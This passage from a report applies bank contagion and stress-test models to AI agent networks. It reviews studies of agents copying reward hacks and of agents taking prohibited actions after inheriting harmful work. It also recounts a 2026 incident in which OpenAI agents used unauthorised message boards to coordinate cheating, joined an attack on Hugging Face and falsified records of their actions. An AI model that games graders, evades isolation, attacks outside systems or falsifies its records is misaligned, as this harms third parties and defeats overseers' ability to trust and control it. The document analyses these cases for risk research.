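All these calculations need data that supervisors often lack. According to Gai and Kapadia's summary of Upper's survey, banks generally report their loans to one another for only one day each quarter, and leave out loans made and repaid within a day. National supervisors usually have no data on what foreign banks have lent to domestic ones. The parties can also be hard to identify. Bleicher records that Bloomberg urged the SEC in 2010 to support open identifiers for firms and financial products, though Bloomberg also sold data of this kind.

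Researchers often know how much each bank has lent and borrowed in total, but not who lent to whom. A common solution is maximum entropy, which spreads the loans as evenly as the totals allow. Before adjusting for the fact that a bank cannot lend to itself, the estimate is

loan from i to j = total lent by i × total borrowed by j / total of all loans

Suppose C and D have each lent 12, and A and B have each borrowed 12. The formula gives four loans of 12 × 12/24 = 6. In reality, C may have lent all 12 to A, and D all 12 to B. If A fails and repays nothing, whether C or D also fails depends on which set of loans the modeller uses and how much capital each lender has.

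| Capital of C and of D | Failures with estimated loans | Failures with actual loans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | C |
| 5 | C and D | C |

The estimate misses a real failure when the lenders have capital of 8 and predicts a false one when they have 5, so it can understate or overstate contagion. Mistrulli's comparison for Italy shows both errors on a national scale. Replacing the actual loans with maximum-entropy estimates made contagion less likely but increased its reach in the worst cases. Gai and Kapadia's model would predict this, since maximum entropy turns a sparse network into a dense one.

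A supervisor can instead generate many networks that match the known totals and report the range of results. The range is only as reliable as the assumptions about which networks are plausible. Real lending networks tend to have a tightly connected core surrounded by many small banks, so a sample of purely random networks could miss the most dangerous arrangements. Changes in structure are hard to interpret even with better data. When lending in Belgium and Italy became more concentrated on a few large banks, simulations suggested that the risk of contagion fell in Belgium and rose in Italy.

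## Experiments and incidents of contagion between AI agents

A contagion model for banks starts from a map of debts. Between AI agents, a link is anything that carries content from one agent to another, such as a message, a file, the output of a shared tool or an entry in a common memory. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes how problems can spread along these links when one model's output becomes the next model's input and the recipient treats an instruction or error in it as authoritative. The paper proposes measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents and what share of agents adopts a risky behaviour, but it reports no measurements of either.

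### How a link between agents differs from a debt

In the clearing model, debts only redistribute a bank's loss. An agent, however, can send the same bad instruction to thousands of others without weakening it. Because there is no fixed loss to divide, Glasserman and Young's limit on bank contagion, which compares the first bank's loss with the net worth of the others, has no counterpart for agents. A file in shared memory can also affect agents that start work long after its author has stopped.

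Agents are safer than banks in one respect. A bank that has lent to a failed borrower loses money whatever it does next, but harmful content affects an agent only if the agent reads it and acts on it. The agent may instead ignore a harmful instruction, check it or report it. If it does follow the instruction, it can still correct itself, or an operator can reset it. The strength of a link therefore depends on the recipient and on how the content is presented, and most experiments so far have tried to measure this.

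### The contagion theorem

Nagaraj and Lee apply a standard result about random networks to agents. Suppose each agent has *c* contacts on average, with links formed at random, and one randomly chosen agent becomes compromised. Each link from a compromised agent passes the problem on with probability *q*, independently of the other links. The branching ratio is

β = c × q

As in the bank models, a large outbreak is possible only when this ratio is above one. In a very large network, such an outbreak reaches a share S of the agents, where

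S = 1 − exp(−βS)

The equation follows from the probability that an agent escapes the problem. An agent has on average β links that would transmit the problem if the agent at the other end had it. A share S of those other agents have it, so on average βS links transmit it. With random links, the probability that none does is exp(−βS), and this must equal the share of agents that escape, 1 − S.

With 10 contacts and a transmission probability of 15%, β is 1.5 and S is about 58%. S is also the probability that an outbreak takes off, because the first agent has to be among the 58% connected by transmitting links. In the other 42% of cases, the problem dies out.

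| Design | Branching ratio | Size of a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.5 | 58% of agents |
| Four isolated segments | 1.5 in each | 15% of agents |
| One network, transmission halved | 0.75 | None; four agents affected on average |

The figure for four segments assumes that every agent still has ten contacts, all in its own segment. If the operator cut the links between segments without replacing them, each agent would keep only about 2.5 contacts. The branching ratio would fall to about 0.4, and no segment could have a large outbreak.

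Nagaraj and Lee simulated networks of 4,000 agents under the theorem's assumptions. When β was above one, outbreak sizes were on average within about half a percentage point of the formula's predictions.

One of those assumptions is a single starting point. An attacker who compromises an agent in each of the four segments can bring the outbreak back to 58%. Trouble can also begin in many places by accident, for example when many agents receive the same faulty task. Nagaraj and Lee give a version of the equation for an outbreak that starts in a share *g* of the agents at once:

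S = 1 − (1 − g) × exp(−βS)

In the network with halved transmission, one compromised agent affects four agents on average, counting itself. If 5% of the agents start out compromised, about 15% end up compromised. A branching ratio below one rules out a large outbreak from one agent, but contagion can still triple the number of agents initially compromised by a shared fault.

A compromised agent may exploit a technical weakness, such as a shared password, or persuade another agent to do something by making the request look authorised. If an agent affected by either route can pass the problem on by both, the two branching ratios add up. A technical ratio of 0.8 and a persuasion ratio of 0.4 then give a total of 1.2, which is above the threshold of one and enough for an outbreak that reaches 31% of the agents. If persuaded agents can only persuade others in turn, the outcome depends on the larger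 ratio, 0.8, and the network stays below the threshold. Nobody knows which case is closer to real networks. In both cases, dividing the network's technical links into segments doesn't stop the problem from spreading by persuasion between segments if all agents can still write to one another.

### How often agents copy a cheat

The transmission probability is the easiest of these quantities to study, because an experimenter can show an agent something bad and see what it does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its test file, so no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write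 code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

In most of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Code in the record was usually labeled automatically as "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in this record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

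| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The effect of exposure is the increase over the first column. For one cheat, this increase ranges from 41 to 77 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 is not in the table. In a separate test of 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it never cheated and always reported the faulty test.

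The results for GPT-5.6 Terra also cast doubt on the theorem's assumption that links act independently. One cheat in the record reduced the share of honest agents by about half, from 83% to 42%. If each further cheat had the same proportional effect, three would have left about 11% honest, but 32% stayed honest. Some agents seem to stay honest on some problems however often they see the cheat, so a model with independent links would overestimate spread where agents have many affected contacts.

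The high starting rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Luna came largely from one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Neither group had seen another agent cheat, so shared instructions could cause much of what looks like contagion in a team.

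Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. But between 6% and 44% of agents cheated with an empty record, depending on the instructions, so it is hard to tell how many of the 59 were copying.

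Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one that the record labelled as accepted. In a test without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

Vaid also gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. It seems that most of the effect depended on the first agent's conversation, so replacing the agent removed most of it.

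### Inheriting another agent's harmful work

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, examines agents that take over a task halfway through. The researchers built 20 scenarios, including software releases, refunds and medical communication, each with one tool for the safe action and another for a prohibited one. A model with weakened safeguards worked on each task until it was about to take the prohibited action. The researchers then gave the tested agent this history as its own earlier work and told it to continue. A protected log recorded whether the agent took the prohibited action.

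The researchers compared this with an ordinary version of the task and with a direct request for the same harmful action. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the agent carried out the prohibited action.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
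| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

The gap between 0–5% and 40–95% combines two effects, because the inherited history contains a harmful request as well as another agent's work. Inheriting the work added 5 to 45 percentage points compared with the direct request. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek, which caused harm in nine scenarios after inheriting the work but not after the direct request, and in none did the reverse happen. For Qwen, the first pattern occurred in two scenarios and the reverse in one, a difference that could easily be chance.

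A history was most dangerous when it included a complete action ready to carry out. Wu and colleagues cut the histories short at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length and gave them to two of the models. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases in which the shortened history ended with a complete action, and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek caused no harm in any of its 60 cases, but an operator who counted only harm would wrongly conclude that it had resisted successfully. It never completed the safe action, running out of time in 22 cases and leaving the other 38 unresolved.

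Wu and colleagues fit these results into an epidemic model in which a rare spontaneous deviation spreads to agents that would seldom deviate on their own. Even a tiny rate of such deviations would eventually produce a first case. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, 10,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one deviation. The experiment does not establish that the rate is this low, because each model ran each scenario only once, and zero harmful outcomes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

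The experiment also did not show a cascade, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Each test covered one handover, and no agent passed anything on. If the true transmission probability were 40–95% and every affected agent could infect others, an average of 1.1 to 2.5 successors per affected agent would bring the branching ratio to one. But the histories came from a model altered to produce them, and an agent has more reason to trust what looks like its own past work than a message from an unfamiliar agent.

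The same study examined whether supposedly separate runs could exchange information in 14 public set-ups for testing AI agents. In one common coding set-up, a run could read what another had written. A different tool's default settings prevented this. Runs can therefore be linked in ways the operator never intended, although the study did not test whether agents would find and use these links.

### Telling contagion from noise

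Agents that grade one another's work might also pass on preferences, such as a preference for step-by-step explanations. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) tested three agents that ran on the same DeepSeek model. In each of 20 rounds, one agent produced two answers using different reasoning strategies, and another picked the winner. A simple rule then made the winning strategy more likely in future. Liu measured contagion as the resulting change in the first agent's mix of strategies, relative to its starting mix.

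The average change was 0.202. When Liu replaced the graders with coin flips, the average was still 0.134, because random verdicts also change the mix of strategies. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.180). With only six pairs of agents in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect, but it provides little evidence of one.

Liu also reports that the three agents would amplify one another's preferences in a fully connected network, because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of influences is about 1.39, above a threshold of one. This does not strengthen the result, because the matrix gives each agent an influence of 1 on itself, so any positive influence between all the agents pushes the eigenvalue above one. If every pair had the coin-flip average of 0.134, the eigenvalue would be 1 + 2 × 0.134, or about 1.27, and the system would count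 as amplifying even though its graders had no preferences. Vaid's comparisons are more convincing because they varied one feature of the record at a time and included a baseline of agents that had not seen a cheat.

### Whether denser networks spread more errors

More contacts give an error more paths to spread, but they also let an agent check its answer against others. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) work out when a network can be both accurate and resistant to contagion. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and those of its neighbours. An agent needs at least 16 neighbours for this vote to be right 90% of the time.

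On the other side, each link from an agent that holds an error has an expected exposure of 0.12 while the error lasts. If a third of exposed agents adopt the error and each agent has *k* neighbours, then

branching ratio = k × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.04k

This stays below one for up to 24 neighbours, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If two thirds of exposed agents adopt the error, the limit falls to 12 neighbours, so no number meets both. The workable range is probably narrower in practice, because the calculation assumes the agents' errors are independent.

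The result also depends on whether a sender's influence on each recipient weakens as it gains contacts. If every sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, as banks in Gai and Kapadia's model divide a fixed total of loans, extra links weaken the existing ones and the branching ratio doesn't depend on density. An agent can copy a message with very little effort, so the version in which each link has a fixed strength seems closer to most agent networks. However, a recipient that reads hundreds of messages may give each one less attention.

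Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of the model Grok 4.3 and 36 fictional questions. They gave one agent a false answer and connected it to two, four or five others. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of these neighbours respectively adopted the false answer, or one third in each case.

That constant third came from the design. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and a score of 0.80 for the false report. The six source scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, and two were below 0.80. The model followed the higher score in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that more links mean more exposures, but it does not measure how readily agents accept false reports without such scores.

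It also shows that, in a small network, a branching ratio above one does not necessarily signal a large outbreak. When the first agent had four or five neighbours, it passed the error to more than one other agent on average. But in the 12 questions that the researchers followed to the end, the error reached only a third of the other agents, because at most two agents in the network could ever adopt it.

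### Spread through whole networks

Vaid's largest experiment allowed cheating to spread over several steps. Each of the 12 networks had 256 agents, and each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the remaining 191 could choose either. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% at the end.

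Much of this cheating did not come from the planted agent. Only its six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 free agents, could see its code in the first round, but 11% of the free agents cheated. A follow-up experiment suggests one reason. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Seeing those failures may have led agents to expect that honest work would not succeed. The outbreak therefore started in many places, because every agent faced the same impossible task.

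Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This fits the controlled tests in which Vaid chose what each agent saw. The 44% is not the probability of transmission across a single link, however, because some agents had several cheating neighbours. A more serious limitation is that cheating spread on only one of the two problems used. On the other, with the same model, network and instructions, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although a planted agent did so in every round.

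Cheating also spread among 100 DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. After one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, the platform automatically added them to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques. The technology site tbreak reports that the group had solved 37 problems before this, and then submitted false solutions to the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by warning others or filing complaints, but they couldn't stop the false proofs. Only about one agent in seven cheated, yet all the remaining problems received false solutions, so harm can spread much faster through a network's output than through its members.

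### The message boards of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found one another on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, who work for the nonprofit evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and records of the agents' reasoning.

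OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. In a later summary, Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of the agents' efforts to help one another cheat on the test.

The network had a hierarchy. One agent set up the board, and a second agent with the same task became its main coordinator. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the founder, whose computing budget was running out, as handing over to a successor with more resources. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent around 10% of all work assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July as others took over. Recipients often passed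 parts of their work on to other agents. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents recruited others, pressing them to risk failing their own tasks by running experiments for the group's benefit.

This structure differs from the random network in the contagion theorem. A message on a board can reach every reader in one step, so its spread does not depend on chains of links between pairs of agents. Dividing the agents into segments would limit the spread only if each segment had its own board. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when the runs of all the attack's main coordinators ended. But many other agents stopped at the same time, and the investigators could not establish why, so the fall does not show how much the network depended on its coordinators.

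The investigators can partly explain how the board formed. The agents all used the same internal service for installing software, and some noticed traces there of others working in parallel. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given a task that was unintentionally impossible. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board. Another board had appeared about five hours earlier, but agents used it far less, and the investigators do not explain why.

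It is also unclear how much training contributed to the behaviour. In a presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The investigation did not cover that period or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. A small fraction of the agents' communication was missing from the data, and about 7% of the agents had falsified some records of their own actions, on a small scale as far as the investigators could tell.

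A second board was a public wiki called DSEWiki. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of its editing history that found about 18,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems, including answers to tasks and advice on getting round restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board. Nobody outside the company has established how the agents all came to the same site. They may have shared its address through an unknown internal channel, received similar inputs that pointed there, or found it independently on the open web.

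The Hugging Face figures do not establish how strong the contagion was. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Most of the 533 were therefore probably already inclined to cheat, and there is no comparison group of similar agents without a board. The board's growth does not reveal a branching ratio either, because many agents joined on 10 and 11 July as a result of OpenAI launching new batches, and not necessarily because existing members attracted them.

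### Which parameters have been measured

The evidence is uneven for the five inputs a contagion model of agents needs: how often problems start, which agents are in contact with each other, how likely a recipient is to act on what it receives, whether it passes the problem on, and how long it stays affected.

| Parameter | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | Vaid: from 0% to 44% of agents with an empty record cheated | Depends heavily on the task and on one sentence in the instructions |
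| Contacts | Wijk and colleagues: about 1,200 agents on one board | Unknown how many messages each agent read |
| Probability of acting | Vaid: 41 to 77 points higher after one accepted cheat; Wu and colleagues: 5 to 45 points above a direct request | Impossible tasks in one study, artificial histories in the other |
| Passing it on | Vaid: cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds | Occurred on one of two problems |
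| Recovery | Vaid: little effect remained when a fresh agent took over | No study measured how long an affected agent stays affected |

The probability of acting is the best measured of these, but it varies too much between settings for a single number to carry over. In Vaid's tests, it was close to one for GPT-5.6 Luna and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. Even the ranking of models may change, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In an experiment by Hansen and Lee that Nagaraj and Lee describe, language models traded on private information while seeing what others had done. Without special instructions, cascades of imitation appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20% for the human finance professionals in the original study. A model that copies another agent's accepted code may therefore still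 trade quite independently.

Vaid's figures may be most useful for situations like the one in July, in which many agents face an impossible task and an automatic grader, and can see one another's work. The incident shows that such conditions can occur by accident. The figures are probably too high for an ordinary network whose tasks can be completed honestly, because cheating gives agents less of an advantage there. Wu and colleagues' results are hardest to extend to messages between strangers, because the agents in that study received the harmful work as their own history.

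No study has estimated a branching ratio for a network in real use. Overall failure counts cannot distinguish contagion from a shared fault. To tell them apart, an operator would have to log which agent read which message and what it did next, and randomly vary which agents can see whose work. Vaid's records and planted agents come close to this in the laboratory. Nobody had planned such a comparison in the July incident, so even with a thousand detailed transcripts, nobody could tell which agents cheated because of the board and which would have cheated anyway.

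## Stress tests of banks and of AI agent populations

A stress test estimates how an institution or system would fare in a specified severe scenario. Unlike share prices and incident logs, it can cover dangers that have never occurred. But a poorly chosen scenario can make the result misleading, and several banks have collapsed soon after passing.

### How a supervisor tests a bank

The supervisor starts with a scenario, usually a recession described by figures for output, unemployment, interest rates and asset prices. Models translate it into losses on each type of loan and investment, and into the income the bank would still earn. Leaving aside taxes and dividends,

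capital after stress = starting capital + income before losses − losses

A bank that ends up below the required level has to raise capital or pay out less of it.

In early 2009, US supervisors tested the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two thirds of the banking system's assets. In the harsher of two scenarios, output fell by 3.3% in 2009 and grew by 0.5% in 2010. Unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and house prices fell by 22% and then another 7%.

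| Harsher scenario, all 19 firms | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Projected losses in 2009 and 2010 | 599 |
| Income and reserves available to absorb them | 363 |
| Extra capital needed, measured from the end of 2008 | 185 |
| Part already covered by early 2009 | 110 |
| Capital still to be raised | 75 |

Projected losses came to 9.1% of loans over two years, worse than in the 1930s. Ten firms were short of capital, and Bank of America needed the most, about $34 billion. The total capital needed was the sum of these shortfalls and, as in SRISK, other firms' surpluses were not subtracted. The ten firms had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever private investors would not. Nine succeeded, but GMAC, formerly the lending arm of General Motors, needed government money.

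Bernanke later called the 2009 bank stress test a critical turning point in the crisis. But the published results came with a government guarantee, so the effect of the test alone is unknown. The adverse scenario was also less extreme than it looked. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than the scenario assumed, although house prices fell far less.

US rules now use stress test results to set capital requirements. The Federal Reserve tests banks with at least $100 billion of assets every one or two years. The largest projected fall in a bank's capital ratio, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes its stress capital buffer, which must be at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% under stress and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%, on top of the 4.5% minimum.

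In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models and consulting on each year's scenarios. Outsiders could then find mistakes, but a bank that knows the test in advance could move into assets whose losses the models underestimate.

### Modelling how firms react to one another

In a bottom-up test, each bank applies the supervisor's scenario to its own portfolio with its own models. The bank knows its portfolio in detail, but it has a reason to be optimistic. In a top-down test, the supervisor applies one model to every bank, which makes the results comparable but can miss features specific to each bank. Both tests usually take the scenario as given, so a bank that plans to survive by selling bonds may pass even if every other bank plans to sell the same bonds.

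A system-wide test includes these reactions. The Bank of England ran one in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. The firms first described what they would sell and borrow during a hypothetical ten-day market shock. The Bank combined the answers, estimated their effect on prices and funding, and asked the firms to respond again to the revised scenario.

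Some of the plans were incompatible. Funds expected to borrow more cash through repo than banks intended to lend them. The firms' combined actions also made the initial shock worse, particularly in corporate bonds. The exercise had no pass mark because its purpose was to understand the market.

The results depended on firms predicting their own behaviour in a crisis. With AI agents, an operator could run the agents themselves through successive rounds instead of using a questionnaire.

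### Three failures of scenario choice

In July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, and Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. That November, Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue programme, largely because of its banks. The test scenario had covered some of the right risks but was not severe enough. It assumed fairly mild losses on property loans and treated government bonds as safe if banks planned to hold them until repayment. Under a harsher Irish test in March 2011, four banks needed €24 billion in extra capital.

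Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the European stress test of July 2011 with a post-stress capital ratio of 10.4%, against a pass mark of 5%. Three months later, governments had to break it up. Dexia relied on short-term borrowing, and lenders withdrew as they grew worried about its holdings of southern European government debt. A deeper recession in the scenario would not have exposed this weakness, because the test measured whether losses would use up the bank's capital, not whether the bank could keep borrowing.

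Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenarios combined a recession with low or falling interest rates. Falling rates raise the value of existing bonds, but the bank was vulnerable to rising rates. It had grown so quickly that its first supervisory test was not due until 2024. Even if it had been tested earlier, a test based on those scenarios would probably have missed its main problem.

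A reverse stress test starts from failure and looks for the scenarios that would cause it. Silicon Valley Bank held about $91 billion of bonds that it planned to keep until repayment, and losses on these did not reduce its reported capital. With an average duration of around six years, the bonds would lose about 6% of their value, or $5.5 billion, for each percentage point that interest rates rose. The bank had about $16 billion of capital, so a three-point rise would be enough to eliminate that capital. By the end of 2022, the unreported loss had reached about $15 billion. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day the following March.

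### Automated wealth management in a simulated market

The most detailed stress model of AI agents in finance so far concerns investment advice. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates agents that manage portfolios of 20 large US shares and cash for many clients. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli sets the correlation between their views using measurements of real ones.

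Each agent predicts which shares will do well. Part of the prediction is common to all AI models, part is specific to the agent's model provider, and part reflects the individual client. The agent updates the portfolio when the client talks to it, which clients do more often after large market moves.

Each agent also checks risk every day. Half the agents have a volatility target, which makes them sell when their portfolio's estimated volatility rises too high. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's exposure after the portfolio falls 15% from its peak. This selling lowers prices and raises measured volatility, which can trigger more selling.

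Share returns in the model come from 8,312 days of real data between 1990 and 2022. Agents' orders push prices away from these returns by an amount proportional to the square root of the orders the market has not yet absorbed. The baseline assumes agents manage 5% of the market. This figure is hypothetical because nobody has data on such trading at scale.

Kohli measures forced selling by the worst five-day fall the agents cause, at the 1% level. This is a value-at-risk for the agents' effect on the market.

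| Share of market managed by agents | Five-day fall exceeded 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 15% | 2.2% |

Agents barely change ordinary volatility. In one ten-year simulation, it was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor watching only volatility would miss the danger.

The forced selling was also about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older type of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client monthly. The size of this difference is uncertain, with a ratio of 1.82 ± 0.79 at the baseline share.

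### Concentration, crowding and forced selling

Kohli summarises how similar the agents' views are by calculating how many independent investors would have views that vary as much on average:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of variation specific to the client, ρ is the share of the remaining variation common to all providers, and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and takes ρ = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' market simulation. In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which gives an H of 0.66. The effective number is then 1 / (0.6 × 0.823), or about 2.0, however many clients there are. It would reach only 3.5 even with countless small providers.

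Such similarity did not measurably increase market-wide selling. Replacing the providers' actual market shares with ten providers of equal size changed the measure of forced selling by 0.2%, with a margin of 5% either way. An agent that comes to prefer one stock usually sells another to buy it, so similar views move money between stocks more than out of the market. A volatility rule, by contrast, makes agents sell everything at once.

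Kohli concludes that concentration drives crowding into and out of individual shares, while synchronised automatic rules drive market-wide selling. The evidence for the claim about automatic rules is much stronger. Having ten equal providers reduced the measure of crowding by only 1% in the baseline and by 5% when agents acted more strongly on their views, with a margin of 3% in both cases. Making views more personal reduced it by 10% and 15%, respectively. Similar views do seem to cause crowding, but the number of providers matters little as long as their models agree.

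Concentration mattered most when only one provider's models went wrong. A false, pessimistic signal sent to a provider with 80% of agents pushed the market down by about 1.05%. The market fell 0.67% when the affected provider had 40% of agents, and 0.19% when it had 10%. When every provider received the signal, the way agents were divided among providers made almost no difference.

The remedies that worked best changed the automatic rules. Giving agents different volatility targets and loss thresholds reduced forced selling by 52%, and spreading trades over five days reduced it by 24%. Combining both with a limit on agents' trading in stressed markets reduced it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Adding random noise to agents' views made forced selling worse and greatly increased trading costs.

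The best remedy also depended on the rule. Varying the settings reduced selling by 65% when every agent had a volatility target, but by only 8%, within the margin of error, when every agent had a drawdown rule. Slower trading reduced selling more under drawdown rules (34%) than under volatility targets (19%). Kohli's simplified theory had predicted the reverse, which is a good reason to simulate a rule before imposing it.

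### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also replayed seven periods of market stress with agents managing 10% of the market. The table shows five of them.

| Period | Fall without agents | Change in the fall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | +2.5 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.5 |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | +1.8 |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | +8.6 |
| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | −0.2 |

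The agents made fast crashes deeper. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back as volatility fell, before the market reached its lowest point. They therefore caused large falls along the way but did not make the lowest point lower. The remedies cut the extra fall in 2020 from 8.6 to 2.5 points, but the 2.5-point figure has a margin of error of 2.6 points because each case had only three simulations.

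These figures probably overstate what agents would have added. The historical returns already include selling by investors with similar rules, and some of those investors might have been the agents' clients. The model adds the agents' selling without removing any of the original selling. But the model covers only large US shares, which are easier to sell than most corporate bonds.

### A fragility index

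A supervisor cannot see every agent's views and rules, so Kohli proposes an index based on totals:

fragility = 10,000 × Y × σ × √(flow volatility) / (1 − κ)

Y measures how strongly trading moves prices, and σ is the market's daily volatility. Flow volatility is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily trading, as a fraction of market volume. The loop gain, κ, measures how much a price fall triggers selling that lowers prices further. If Y is 1, σ is 1%, flow volatility is 0.04 and κ is 0.2, the index is 100 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 25.

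Kohli simulated 240 artificial economies with different settings, measuring the index in the first half of each simulation and forced selling in the second. A formula relating the two was fitted on 160 of the economies and explained 56% of the variation in forced selling in the other 80. The agents' market share explained 23%, the similarity of their views explained 12%, and provider concentration explained none. Leaving out the loop gain did not weaken the forecast, so most of the information came from how much the agents traded together and how easily prices moved.

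This test is easier than a real market would be, because prices in the economies follow the same law that Kohli used to derive the index. If prices instead respond in direct proportion to orders and every agent has an automatic risk rule, raising the agents' market share from 5% to 20% increases the 1% five-day fall from 3.1% to 10.5%, and the loop gain matters more.

The index would also need trading platforms to identify which orders came from agents. It uses only sums, so platforms would not have to reveal any client's trades. They could combine encrypted totals and add random noise to protect individuals. With 10 million clients in the simulation, a trading limit triggered by the noisy total worked as well as one triggered by the exact total.

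### A proposed stress test for correlated AI models

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) proposes adding a "Macroprudential AI Stress Test" to existing stress tests. Supervisors would give the AI models of many institutions the same extreme misleading signal, measure how similarly the models respond, and then account for how the resulting price changes affect later predictions. Institutions whose models were highly correlated would need to hold more capital.

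The proposal comes from a model in which AI traders' errors feed on themselves. If each round of losses causes further losses equal to a share r of the previous round, the total is

total loss = initial loss × (1 + r + r² + …) = initial loss / (1 − r)

Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would turn an initial loss of 10% into a total loss of 11.8% to 15.4%. They suggest tracking the danger with an index, the product of the share of institutions using AI, the correlation between their signals and the strength of the feedback. Their estimates of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28 give an index of about 0.12. But r also depends on how strongly trades move prices, which the index leaves out, so two markets with the same index could amplify losses by very different amounts.

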